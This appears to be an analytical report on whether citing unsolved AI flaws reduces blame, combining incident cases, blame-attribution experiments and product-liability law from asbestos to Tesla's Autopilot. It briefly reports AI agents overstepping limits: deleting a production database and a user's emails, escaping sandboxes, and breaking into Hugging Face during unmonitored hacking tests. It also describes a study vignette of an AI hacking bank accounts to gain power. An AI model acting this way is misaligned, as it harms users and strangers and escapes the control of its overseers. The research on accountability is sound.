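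## Whether the explanation lowers blame

Replit's chief executive accepted the blame for a deleted database and kept his customer, while Air Canada disowned its chatbot and lost. But OpenAI defended itself against Mark Walters and won. In the best-known cases, what people said had only a loose connection with what happened to them:

| Case | Claim made | Was a safeguard available? | Consequence for the speaker |
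|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft, 2016) | Nobody can predict all misuse without learning from mistakes | Yes: a smaller trial | Apologised and withdrew Tay |
| BlenderBot (Meta, 2022) | Safety is an open problem, and public demos help solve it | Partly: Meta already admitted only consenting adults | Bad press, but the demo continued |
| Bing (Microsoft, 2023) | Long chats confuse the model | Yes: a cap on length | Bad press; Microsoft added the cap |
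| Grok (xAI, 2025) | A bug, or bad training data | Yes: a filter, a partial rollout, an off switch | Questions from Congress, but also a Pentagon contract |
| Walters (OpenAI, 2023) | We took care and warned users | Perhaps: Walters offered no evidence of one | Won the lawsuit |
| Gemma (Google, 2025) | All language models hallucinate | Probably: refusing such questions | Took the model off one website |
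| Starbuck and Keene (Google, 2025–26) | Hallucinations, already addressed or covered by disclaimers | Probably: no AI answers about people who had complained | Judges let both lawsuits proceed |
| Suicide lawsuits (OpenAI, 2025–26) | Safety training may degrade in long chats | Yes: parental controls, review of repeated flags | Lawyers cite the admission; no ruling on liability |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026) | Misaligned agents did what no human directed | Yes: a monitor, or a longer pause | State investigations and subpoenas |
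| Wiki and Medicare (OpenAI, 2026) | Misalignment was a research question; the actions were unintended | Yes: limits on web access, earlier warnings | Questions from Congress, an Australian inquiry |
| Avianca (Schwartz, 2023) | I did not know ChatGPT could invent cases | Yes: looking them up | A $5,000 penalty |
| Air Canada (2024) | We are not liable for the chatbot | Yes: quoting the policy page | Ordered to pay C$812.02 |
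| OpenClaw inbox (Yue, 2026) | A rookie mistake, and misalignment | Yes: testing on a copy | Lost her own emails |
| Matplotlib (anonymous, 2026) | I don't know why the agent did it | Yes: reading the post first | None known |
| Replit (2025) | This should never be possible | Yes: separate databases | Kept the customer |
| Kiro (Amazon, 2025) | User error, not AI | Yes: a second person's approval | Bad press |

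Nearly every speaker could have used a safeguard that did not depend on solving alignment. The consequences they faced varied far more, and their explanations account for little of that variation. The most serious consequences followed deaths and break-ins, while Microsoft suffered little more than embarrassment over two rude chatbots. Walters's lack of evidence and Schwartz's conduct after his mistake also affected the outcomes.

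Candour also had mixed results. Lawyers and state officials got some of their best material from OpenAI's admissions. Yue and Replit faced few consequences for theirs, but Yue had harmed only herself and Replit had a fix within days.

These cases are famous, so they can't show how often the excuse works. Successful excuses are probably under-represented, because a company whose explanation satisfies everybody doesn't face a lawsuit, a hearing or further news coverage. Safeguards are also easier to think of after the harm has happened.

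### The AI Incident Database

A larger collection helps a little with the first problem. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. The reports are mostly news stories, and anyone can submit a case. They sorted every incident by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Then they read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged with at least one "response", and compared similar incidents with and without a response.

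The editors had meant the tag for official statements by developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 tagged reports qualified. (They give the total as 64 in one passage, but 163 fits their finding that 97 per cent of the tags were wrong.) Many of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. The rest recorded companies' answers to journalists or regulators, in which the companies often blamed somebody else. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing articles by invented, AI-generated authors, its publisher blamed the firm that had supplied the articles. The maker of an inaccurate sepsis-prediction tool said that hospitals could have adjusted it.

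The official statements included one from Microsoft about Tay, one from a security company whose robot hit a 16-month-old boy, and one from Google after its Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to learn and improve, but according to Richards and colleagues they did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

Richards and colleagues conclude that identifying a responsible party does not guarantee accountability. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of incidents with a tagged response.

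This comparison is weaker than it looks because, when nobody knows who made a deepfake, the "response" has to come from parents, schools or legislators. In such cases, the tag measures public demand for action rather than an answer from whoever was responsible. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the database gained 21 tagged responses, none of which could have come from an identified culprit. The scarcity of official statements is better evidence, since the developer and deployer were both known in 71.5 per cent of incidents, though an editor may have missed a company's blog post.

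Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get better answers than individuals do. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay insulted people, but opened an inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed another organisation. Later events fit this pattern. Hugging Face got a long technical report from OpenAI, while Robby Starbuck had to sue Google. But the Hugging Face incident was also much stranger, which may explain some of the difference.

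This study has no record of which speakers had called the flaw unsolved. Even with a perfect record, it would still be unclear whether that explanation changed anyone's mind, because companies choose their explanations to suit the incident.

### Blaming the algorithm or the user

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by describing the same harm to everyone and changing only the explanation. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments in which some participants read that an algorithm had made a company's mistake and others read that people had. In a preliminary study, 403 people rated an investment company that had lost its customers' money. The average rating was 4.55 when an algorithm was at fault and 3.63 when a manager was. When there was no error, using algorithms instead of employees made no significant difference to the rating.

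The gap in ratings ranged from about a quarter to half of a standard deviation across the studies, a small to moderate effect. The gap also appeared in donations. When an electronics retailer ran a charity appeal that referred to a "Chinese virus", 157 participants could donate up to 150 cents of their pay through the company. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the appeal and 8 cents if managers had.

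Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi think people are lenient because they see an algorithm as less able to intend and plan, and therefore less responsible. In an experiment about faulty cruise control in Fiat Chrysler cars, 251 participants rated the responsibility of an algorithm at 4.53 out of 7 and that of employees at 5.11.

But the leniency disappeared quite easily:

- **A human name.** Among 372 participants, the investment company scored 4.25 when "a financial algorithm program" had erred, but 3.74 when the program was called Charles. That was no better, statistically, than the 3.63 it scored for a human error.
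- **Machine learning.** Among 310 participants who read about offensive posts on Twitter, the company scored 4.76 when an algorithm had selected them. It scored 4.21 when the algorithm was one that "learns" from past data, and 4.20 when employees were at fault.
- **Matters of judgement.** Among 400 participants, a university that had wrongly rejected Asian-American applicants came off worse with an algorithm than with employees if the error lay in judging personality (3.76 against 4.28). The order was reversed if it lay in test scores.

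Participants were also harsher when the algorithm interacted with customers. A chatbot such as Grok has every feature that removed the reduction in blame. It has a name, learns from data, talks to its users and answers questions that call for judgement. A company is therefore unlikely to reduce its own blame much by blaming its chatbot.

That inference needs some caution because the experiments predate ChatGPT. Humanised descriptions also don't always affect judgments. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants judged an AI that had given bad medical advice, and describing it in human or mechanical terms made no significant difference. De Freitas (2025), however, agrees in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that people judge humanised AI more harshly. He also reports that people tend to blame the AI first and then lose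 trust in other companies' AI systems. Saying that "the whole industry has this problem" may therefore harm the industry.

Companies sometimes blame their users, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) tested this response with 586 Americans who read about a fictitious airline's faulty chatbot. The news story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developers or the customers, and the airline then denied responsibility and blamed the customers. When the airline also expressed sympathy, its reputation scored about 4.3 out of 7, whoever the news story had blamed. Without sympathy, it scored 3.96 when the story also blamed customers and 3.46 when the story blamed someone else.

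All the participants read a denial, so the experiment can't show whether the airline would have done better by admitting fault. It does suggest that a kind tone protects a company's reputation without making its excuse any more true. In *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a summary of their findings for marketers, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi make the more substantial recommendation that companies publicise any technology they have supervising the algorithm. Consumers reacted less negatively when a company had such technology.

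### Calling the AI autonomous

When a company says that its AI agent acted on its own, it claims that the agent made a choice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI chose for itself in a story where it hacks bank accounts and people lose money. About 160 participants read one of three versions. In the first, the user ordered the hacking. In the second, the user asked the AI only to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI chose both the goal and the method because it wanted more influence over society.

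On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the blame of the user who ordered the hacking at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the AI chose the method, its blame rose to 74 and the user's fell to 50. An AI that had developed its own ambition for power scored almost the same, at 73. Participants evidently cared a lot about who had decided to break the law, but hardly at all about whether the AI had also chosen the goal. Philosophers and safety researchers usually see an enormous difference between an AI that chooses only the method and one that also chooses the goal.

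In another experiment, with 159 people, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. The developer had either found the danger in testing and released the system anyway, or skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer an important cause in both versions. Adding the developer reduced the blame on the user but had little effect on the blame on the AI.

So autonomy seems to shift blame from the user to the machine without reducing the developer's blame much. The operator of the Matplotlib agent had more to gain from saying "it acted on its own" than OpenAI did. But Carro and Lagnado always described a careless developer, and they varied the kind of carelessness along with the AI's autonomy. How people would judge a careful developer of a very autonomous system remains an open question.

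Others also have to take on the AI's share of the fault, because an AI can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and an agent that deleted business data. (This is Tin Trung Nguyen of the University of Maryland, not the Nguyen who criticised OpenAI's vocabulary.) Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. Then they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

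In the first round, 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. Three of them gave identical answers about the manuscript: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another spread it in proportion, which gave the victim 12 per cent, the company 47 and the user 41. The third raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, and lowered the company's to 30. In a claim for $100,000 under a rule that deducts the victim's share, the third participant's change would have cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

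When the AI was removed as an option, victims or users took on some of its share of the blame in 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed it. Much of this came from spreading the AI's share proportionally among the remaining parties, but 27 per cent of answers shifted more than that to victims or users. Some people may simply have changed their minds, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI left in, and the jurors did not deliberate. A company can still benefit from suggesting that its AI is guilty, even if it doesn't convince a jury.

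Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by a researcher named Joo, in which people blamed an AI more when it seemed to have a human-like mind. They also blamed the company less in that case, but only if they had to divide a fixed amount of blame rather than rate each party separately. A jury that apportions fault has to divide a fixed amount, while a newspaper reader can get angry with the chatbot without being any less angry with the company.

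Whether a machine broke a norm may affect blame more than the fact that it is a machine. In the first two of three studies, with 628 participants in all, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, and that this effect did not differ between humans and machines (*Who's to Blame?*).

Killoran and Park (2026) warn in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article from the University of Victoria, that "autonomous decision-making" can become a defence that leaves nobody accountable. They agree that holding an AI morally responsible is a mistake, but they don't want institutions to dismiss people who blame one, because the complaints contain information. "I don't know how it works" points to poor transparency, "I couldn't change what it decided" to a lack of human control, and "it should never allow that to happen" to a broken norm. This seems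 a sensible way to read complaints, though nobody has shown that it helps investigators find the cause faster.

### Calling the flaw unsolvable

Nobody appears to have tested whether people blame a company less when it says that no one knows how to fix the flaw. The experiments on algorithms and autonomy varied who or what made the mistake. A company that cites an unsolved problem is making a claim about its own ability to prevent the mistake, which it can do without blaming the machine.

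There are indirect reasons to expect the explanation to lower blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues used a psychological model in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a party had a duty to prevent it and was able to. They compared pairs of parties that had both contributed to a harm. The party that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with the 58 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that people would blame a company less if they believed it couldn't have prevented a failure.

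But a juror who thinks of the precautions that a company skipped has no reason to be lenient, and a company that blames unsolved alignment also admits that it could foresee the harm. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, participants thought the developer that had found the danger in its tests could foresee the harm better than anyone else in the story, including the user who ordered the hacking.

The closest thing to a test comes from radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found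 it.

Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced support for the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people assume AI is "magic and gets everything perfect" and become more sympathetic once they know it makes errors.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to cite a known limitation as a defense, but it protects a doctor who used the AI, not the company that made it. Another possible explanation is that, if the error rate was low, participants concluded that a bleed the AI missed must have been very hard to see. An error rate is also a specific fact that can be checked, unlike the statement that all models make mistakes.

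How people use a fallible tool also affects how jurors judge them. The same team later presented the brain bleed case to nearly 300 mock jurors, varying when the radiologist looked at the scan, and jurors reacted differently depending on how the radiologist had used the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. But checking the AI's work may not protect a doctor who then disagrees with it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that lay jurors in American experiments are more likely to hold physicians liable when the physicians reject an AI's recommendation. A doctor who heeds warnings about AI and overrules it may therefore face more legal risk than one who follows its advice.

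De Freitas reports that people blame a company more if it overstated what its AI could do. Saying "nobody can prevent this" is therefore probably risky for a company whose advertising promised the opposite.

### Courts, officials and the public

Officials have become less patient since 2016. Tay led to an apology, whereas the Hugging Face break-in led 15 state attorneys general to order OpenAI to preserve its records, and Australia now plans an AI safety law. Some of this reflects worse incidents and not stricter standards, since a breached government server would have caused alarm in any year. Senator Blackburn's letter to Google is better evidence of a change, because invented accusations were an old and familiar failure by 2025, and she still demanded a shutdown. (She was also the person accused.)

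Courts have ruled both ways. OpenAI won in Georgia in 2025, whereas in 2026 Google failed to get two American lawsuits dismissed and lost in Munich. These rulings don't necessarily conflict, since the courts ruled at different stages and under different laws. Unchecked chatbot output was already hard to defend in 2023 and 2024, as Schwartz and Air Canada found.

Killoran and Park see a shift towards examining the decisions people made about design, deployment and oversight. Their main example is a lawsuit over a tool that allegedly helped the insurer UnitedHealth deny care to elderly patients. The families say the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate, and UnitedHealth replies that human reviewers made every decision. The case is unresolved, so it doesn't yet show whether courts will accept the families' argument.

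Least is known about the public. In a 2021 experiment, participants were lenient towards companies whose algorithms had failed. In a 2026 experiment, a third of mock jurors blamed the AI itself. The two experiments used different stories and asked different questions, so they can't show whether attitudes changed in between. Customers who stay with a company after an incident, as Replit's did, may have forgiven it or may just like the product.

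The way companies respond to incidents may be changing faster. Richards and colleagues found five official responses in a database that covered hundreds of incidents up to March 2025. OpenAI alone reported at least eight cases of misbehaving agents in September and October 2026. It was under investigation at the time, which would encourage any company to publish its own account first.

To test whether the rhetoric itself lowers blame, researchers would have to show participants the same incident, with the same harm, and vary the company's statement. Some participants would read no explanation, others an admission of fault, others that the AI had acted on its own, and others that nobody in the industry can yet prevent such failures. The researchers should also vary whether the company had skipped a known safeguard. If the claim that nobody can prevent such failures lowered blame equally in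 both cases, participants would be responding to the words, whereas if it lowered blame only when the company had skipped nothing, they would be judging the excuse on its merits.

Participants should both rate each party separately and divide a fixed amount of fault, since Joo's results differed between the two methods. A mock trial could include an expert who explains what the company might have done. Researchers could also repeat the same experiment every year or two to see whether the excuse was becoming less effective.

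## Known but unsolved defects in other products

Nobody seems to have tested whether people forgive a company that says a flaw is unfixable, but judges have been ruling on that argument for more than fifty years. Makers of asbestos, medicines, blood products, software and cars have argued that they could not yet remove a danger from their products. Some said nobody had known about the danger, while others said experts had known for years but could not prevent it. AI companies will mostly have to argue that nobody could prevent the failure, because they have spent years telling the public that models make mistakes.

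### Asbestos

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of a day he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then mesothelioma, a cancer. He died before his lawsuit against the insulation's makers came to trial. The jury found six companies liable, and the companies appealed, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968.

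The asbestos companies lost in the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). One medical witness described "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos from before 1935, and the companies' own expert agreed that in the 1930s it was common knowledge that the dust caused asbestosis. The companies relied on a 1945 study of naval shipyards, which found only three cases among insulation workers. But 95 per cent of those men had done the job for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years to appear. The study therefore could not reveal the danger, just as testing a chatbot with single questions cannot reveal how it behaves after a thousand messages.

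The court held each maker to the knowledge of an expert. A maker had to keep up with research and test its own product, in proportion to the danger. None of these companies had ever tested how its insulation affected the people who installed it. An AI developer would find it hard to plead ignorance under this rule, since it usually has better access to its model than any outside expert.

The Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos insulation might be "unavoidably unsafe" and still useful enough to sell, but held that the makers had to warn workers, who were entitled to decide whether to take the risk. From the mid-1960s, three of the companies had printed cautions on their packages advising workers to "avoid breathing the dust". The court called this "black humor", because the workers had no way to avoid it. A manual that tells people to keep an inbox-clearing agent away from strangers' messages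 has the same fault, because the agent has to read those messages to clear the inbox.

The court also held that the makers could not leave the warning to the contractors who bought the insulation. This matters to a developer that expects other firms to build on its model and pass its warnings on to their customers. The court made an exception for a middleman who learns of the danger and deliberately sells the product without a warning.

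Nine years later, in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court went much further. Workers and their families had sued over exposure dating back to the 1930s, and the makers raised the state-of-the-art defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the danger with the scientific knowledge of the time. The court assumed this was true but still refused to allow the defence. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, regardless of whether anyone knew it was dangerous.

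They also thought the price of a product should include the cost of the injuries it causes, and they doubted that a jury could work out what scientists might have discovered in a given year. Their best argument was that the state of the art "is partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research", so a company could benefit from doing less research if ignorance were a defence.

When an AI developer says that nobody can make models reliable, it is fair to ask how much it has spent on finding out. But more spending would not necessarily have solved alignment, and if Großmann's results are right, some guarantees are impossible however much a developer spends.

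### Medicines

The New Jersey judges retreated from that position two years later. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because her father, a doctor, gave her an antibiotic when she was a small child in the early 1960s. He said the drug was Declomycin, made by Lederle Laboratories. Lederle replied that it had not known of this side effect when it supplied the drug.

In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the judges confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," they wrote. In most cases a maker would answer only for dangers that it knew of or could reasonably have discovered. But it would have to prove that it could not have discovered them, since it knows its own field far better than a patient does. (*Beshada* survives in its home territory, and the New Jersey Supreme Court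 restated its rule in 2020.)

Lederle could not have proved ignorance for the whole period. In November 1962 it proposed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that all its drugs of this type carry a warning about children's teeth. The FDA thought there was too little evidence against Declomycin in particular, and Lederle sold it without the warning until December 1963. The court ordered a new trial and added that complaints from doctors or consumers can oblige a maker to warn before any study has confirmed the danger, and that a maker who learns of a danger late must tell the people it has already supplied. An AI company can warn existing users much more easily than Lederle could, because it can put a notice on every user's screen the same day.

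Lederle and other drug makers had also asked for protection under "comment k", the closest American law comes to officially recognizing the unsolved-problem excuse. Comment k is a note to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law. Section 402A makes sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, but comment k exempts products that, "in the present state of human knowledge, are quite incapable of being made safe". Its main example is the early rabies vaccine, which could do serious damage but was worth the risk because untreated rabies kills.

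The exception applies only if the product is valuable enough to justify its known risk, the seller prepares it properly, and it carries a proper warning. The judges in *Feldman* refused to extend the exception to every prescription drug, because better design or manufacture could remove many of the dangers of such drugs. They also held that the maker of an unavoidably dangerous drug could still be strictly liable for failing to warn.

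AI companies could borrow this argument by saying that language models are useful, that nobody can make them fully reliable, and that everyone has seen the disclaimer. But a rabies patient can't get the vaccine's benefit without its risk, whereas ChatGPT could decline to discuss whether Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a murderer and remain just as useful for nearly everything else. A court that applied comment k carefully would therefore ask about the value of the particular use. It would probably also ask whether a developer that left out a safeguard it already used elsewhere had "properly prepared" the product.

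The rarity of a harm doesn't excuse a manufacturer from warning about it either. In *Borel*, the judges relied on an earlier case about a polio vaccine that gave polio to about one person in a million. The maker still had to warn people because the possible harm was so serious.

### Infected blood

Donated blood is probably the closest parallel to a language model's answer. By the 1970s doctors knew that some transfusions caused a type of hepatitis that was neither A nor B. They thought 1 to 3 per cent of British blood carried it, but they could not tell which bags. In May 1988 the American company Chiron announced that it had identified the virus, now called hepatitis C. Details of a test followed in April 1989, and England and Wales began screening all donations in September 1991.

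In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), the High Court of Justice decided the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions after 1 March 1988. The law firm CMS, in *The Hepatitis C case*, calls the ruling the first major decision on strict liability in the UK. The claimants relied on a British statute, based on a 1985 European directive, that makes producers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and they did not accuse anybody of negligence.

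Mr Justice Burton first had to decide whether the blood was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The blood authorities argued that doctors knew about the risk and no precaution could remove it, so the public was entitled to expect only that the service had done whatever it reasonably could.

Burton disagreed. Doctors knew of the risk but didn't tell patients unless they asked, and patients hardly ever did. Patients expected the blood to be clean and had not agreed to "a form of Russian roulette". Burton also held that it made no difference whether the authorities could have avoided the infection. He had heard some twenty days of evidence about precautions, but considering what the authorities might have done would bring back the argument about fault that the directive was meant to spare injured people.

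The authorities also relied on the development-risks defence, the European form of the state-of-the-art defence. It protects a producer who proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not make it possible to discover the defect. The defence failed, even though nobody had a test that could find the virus in a given bag until 1989.

Burton rejected it in three steps:

1. The "defect" that matters is the general risk in the product, not its presence in one particular bag.
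2. The defence exists to protect innovators from dangers that nobody yet knows about. Once accessible research anywhere in the world reveals a risk, it is no longer a development risk.
3. A producer who carries on after that does so "at his own risk", even if he can't tell which items are bad.

A product that is only occasionally faulty can therefore qualify for the defence before anyone knows about the fault, but not afterwards. The risk of hepatitis was known by the 1970s, so the defence no longer covered it.

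Patients would have died without the blood, and Burton accepted that the blood service was obliged to supply it. He still thought that the service should take responsibility for the injuries, "by insurance or otherwise". A court can thus accept that a defendant could not have prevented the harm and still order it to pay compensation. AI companies that cite an unsolved problem usually hope that avoiding blame will also free them from having to pay.

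The parallel with hallucination is very close. A developer knows that its model will make some false statements but not which ones, and on Burton's reasoning, not knowing which ones is no defence. It also wouldn't help that nobody fully understands why models fail, because Burton treated the hepatitis risk as known from the start of the claims in March 1988, two months before Chiron announced that it had found the virus.

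It is harder to decide how broadly to describe a risk. If the known risk is "misalignment", the defence won't protect any AI developer, whatever its model does. If the risk is "several hundred agents break into another company during a hacking test", OpenAI could have claimed in July 2026 that nobody had seen it before. Burton described the risk fairly specifically, as hepatitis from transfusions. For the Hugging Face incident, a comparable description might be that agents escape from their sandboxes, a risk OpenAI had known about since May.

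In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about artificial hips, English judges disagreed with Burton about the meaning of "defective" and held that a court may sometimes consider whether the producer could have avoided the danger. Neither decision depended on his reading of the development-risks defence.

American courts also disagreed about whether strict liability applied to infected blood. In 1975, New Jersey judges decided that it did not apply to a hospital and a charitable blood bank that had supplied blood with undetectable hepatitis, because the service was so important to public health. Illinois judges did impose strict liability. In *Feldman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to extend the blood bank's protection to drug companies because they sell goods for profit. Most AI developers also sell goods for profit.

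The drafters of the European directive considered a rule like comment k but left it out. According to the High Court of Justice, the American Chamber of Commerce in Belgium asked in 1980 for the draft to include special language on "unavoidably unsafe but useful products".

### Europe's new rules for software

A new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 one for products that reach the European market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software accessed online. In the Californian suicide cases, by contrast, OpenAI can still argue that ChatGPT is a service.

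The new directive keeps the development-risks defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. A company that makes toasters loses control of them when it sells them, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it every day, so the developer would apparently have to keep up with what researchers learn after the launch.

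EU courts don't have to follow an English judge, but Burton was interpreting very similar words, and hallucination is an extremely well-known defect. The defence therefore probably won't help a developer much when its model makes something up. The directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

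A claimant still has to show that the product was defective, though a court may presume it was if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Warnings can affect how much safety the public is entitled to expect. Member states may exclude the development-risks defence in some circumstances, as Luxembourg and Finland did under the old directive.

The directive would not have applied to most of the AI incidents of the past decade, even if they had all happened in Europe. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. A family in the Raines' position could sue. Jason Lemkin could not claim for the loss of his business records, and Holmen would need to show that ChatGPT's accusation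 had made him ill.

### Software sold "as is"

Software companies have mostly dealt with unsolved defects by contract. The MIT License, which many programmers attach to code they give away, offers the program "as is", with no warranty of any kind. Commercial licences often have a similar clause and limit damages to the price of the program.

American courts often enforce these terms, at least between businesses. In 1993 the construction company M. A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, which was $1.95 million lower than it had intended. Timberline had already found the bug and given some other customers a corrected version. Washington's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the licence in *M. A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000), so Mortenson could recover no more than it had paid for the program. Timberline fared far better than the blood authorities,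 even though it could fix its defect and they couldn't fix theirs.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had warned against this kind of outcome in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described four barriers to holding anyone responsible for harm from computers: many people contribute to a program, people blame the computer itself, owners claim all the rights to software while disclaiming responsibility for it, and people treat bugs as inevitable. She accepted that large programs contain bugs, but argued that when people regard bugs as a natural hazard, like bad weather, they stop asking whether somebody could have prevented a particular one.

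One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Software errors were involved, but earlier models had physical interlocks that could stop the beam when the software went wrong, and the maker left them out of the Therac-25. All software does have bugs, which was a reason to keep the interlocks. The same argument applies equally to OpenAI's decision to run its hacking tests without a monitor.

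Nissenbaum wanted the profession to develop clear standards of care, and she favoured strict liability for software sold to consumers or likely to affect society seriously. There is a reasonable case against applying strict liability to everyone. A volunteer who publishes a free program can't afford to insure every stranger who uses it, and a word processor that crashes usually loses its owner only an hour's work. The European directive partly reflects this argument by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But it doesn't let commercial suppliers use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. In Europe, "at your sole risk" in a chatbot's terms will therefore give the supplier very little protection against a claim under the directive.

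The excuse that some defects are unavoidable is more truthful for AI than it was for ordinary software. Programmers can usually find and correct the lines that cause a bug, so although software always has bugs, few specific bugs are unavoidable. A developer whose model has defamed someone may have no such lines to correct. This weakens the complaint that the developer should have fixed the model, but not the complaint that it should have installed a safeguard, such as an interlock, to prevent harm when the model fails.

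### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, can keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, but it needs an attentive driver. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert, and has long argued that the technology has limits and that the company warned people about them.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

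In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla maintained that no car on the market, in 2019 or since, would have prevented the crash. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. This is a strong argument against blaming Tesla for not building a car that drives itself perfectly. But the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for, and should have monitored drivers' attention more closely. Neither measure required Tesla to solve automated driving. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their alerts for inattentive drivers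 through a software update.

Tesla's advertising may also have weakened its warnings. The company argued that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, replied that Tesla had used those claims for years to sell the feature. A driver who has heard the chief executive praise a system may not take the warnings in the owner's manual very seriously. An AI company has the same problem when it advertises an expert assistant and warns about mistakes in small print.

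In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and on 9 July several groups filed briefs supporting it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million on the jury's figures.

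The business lobby's objection is more relevant to AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), opposes any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A company that uses the same safeguards as all its competitors can fairly say it had no clear notice of a higher standard. But ruling out such a duty would protect an entire industry that skipped a precaution. In *Feldman*, the New Jersey judges defined the state of the art to include other designs that were practical at the time, as well as common practice. That definition doesn't bind a court applying Florida law, and the *Benavides* appeal was still pending at the last report. If Tesla wins, other companies will be able to cite the case to argue that they need only follow common practice.

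### How far the comparisons apply to AI

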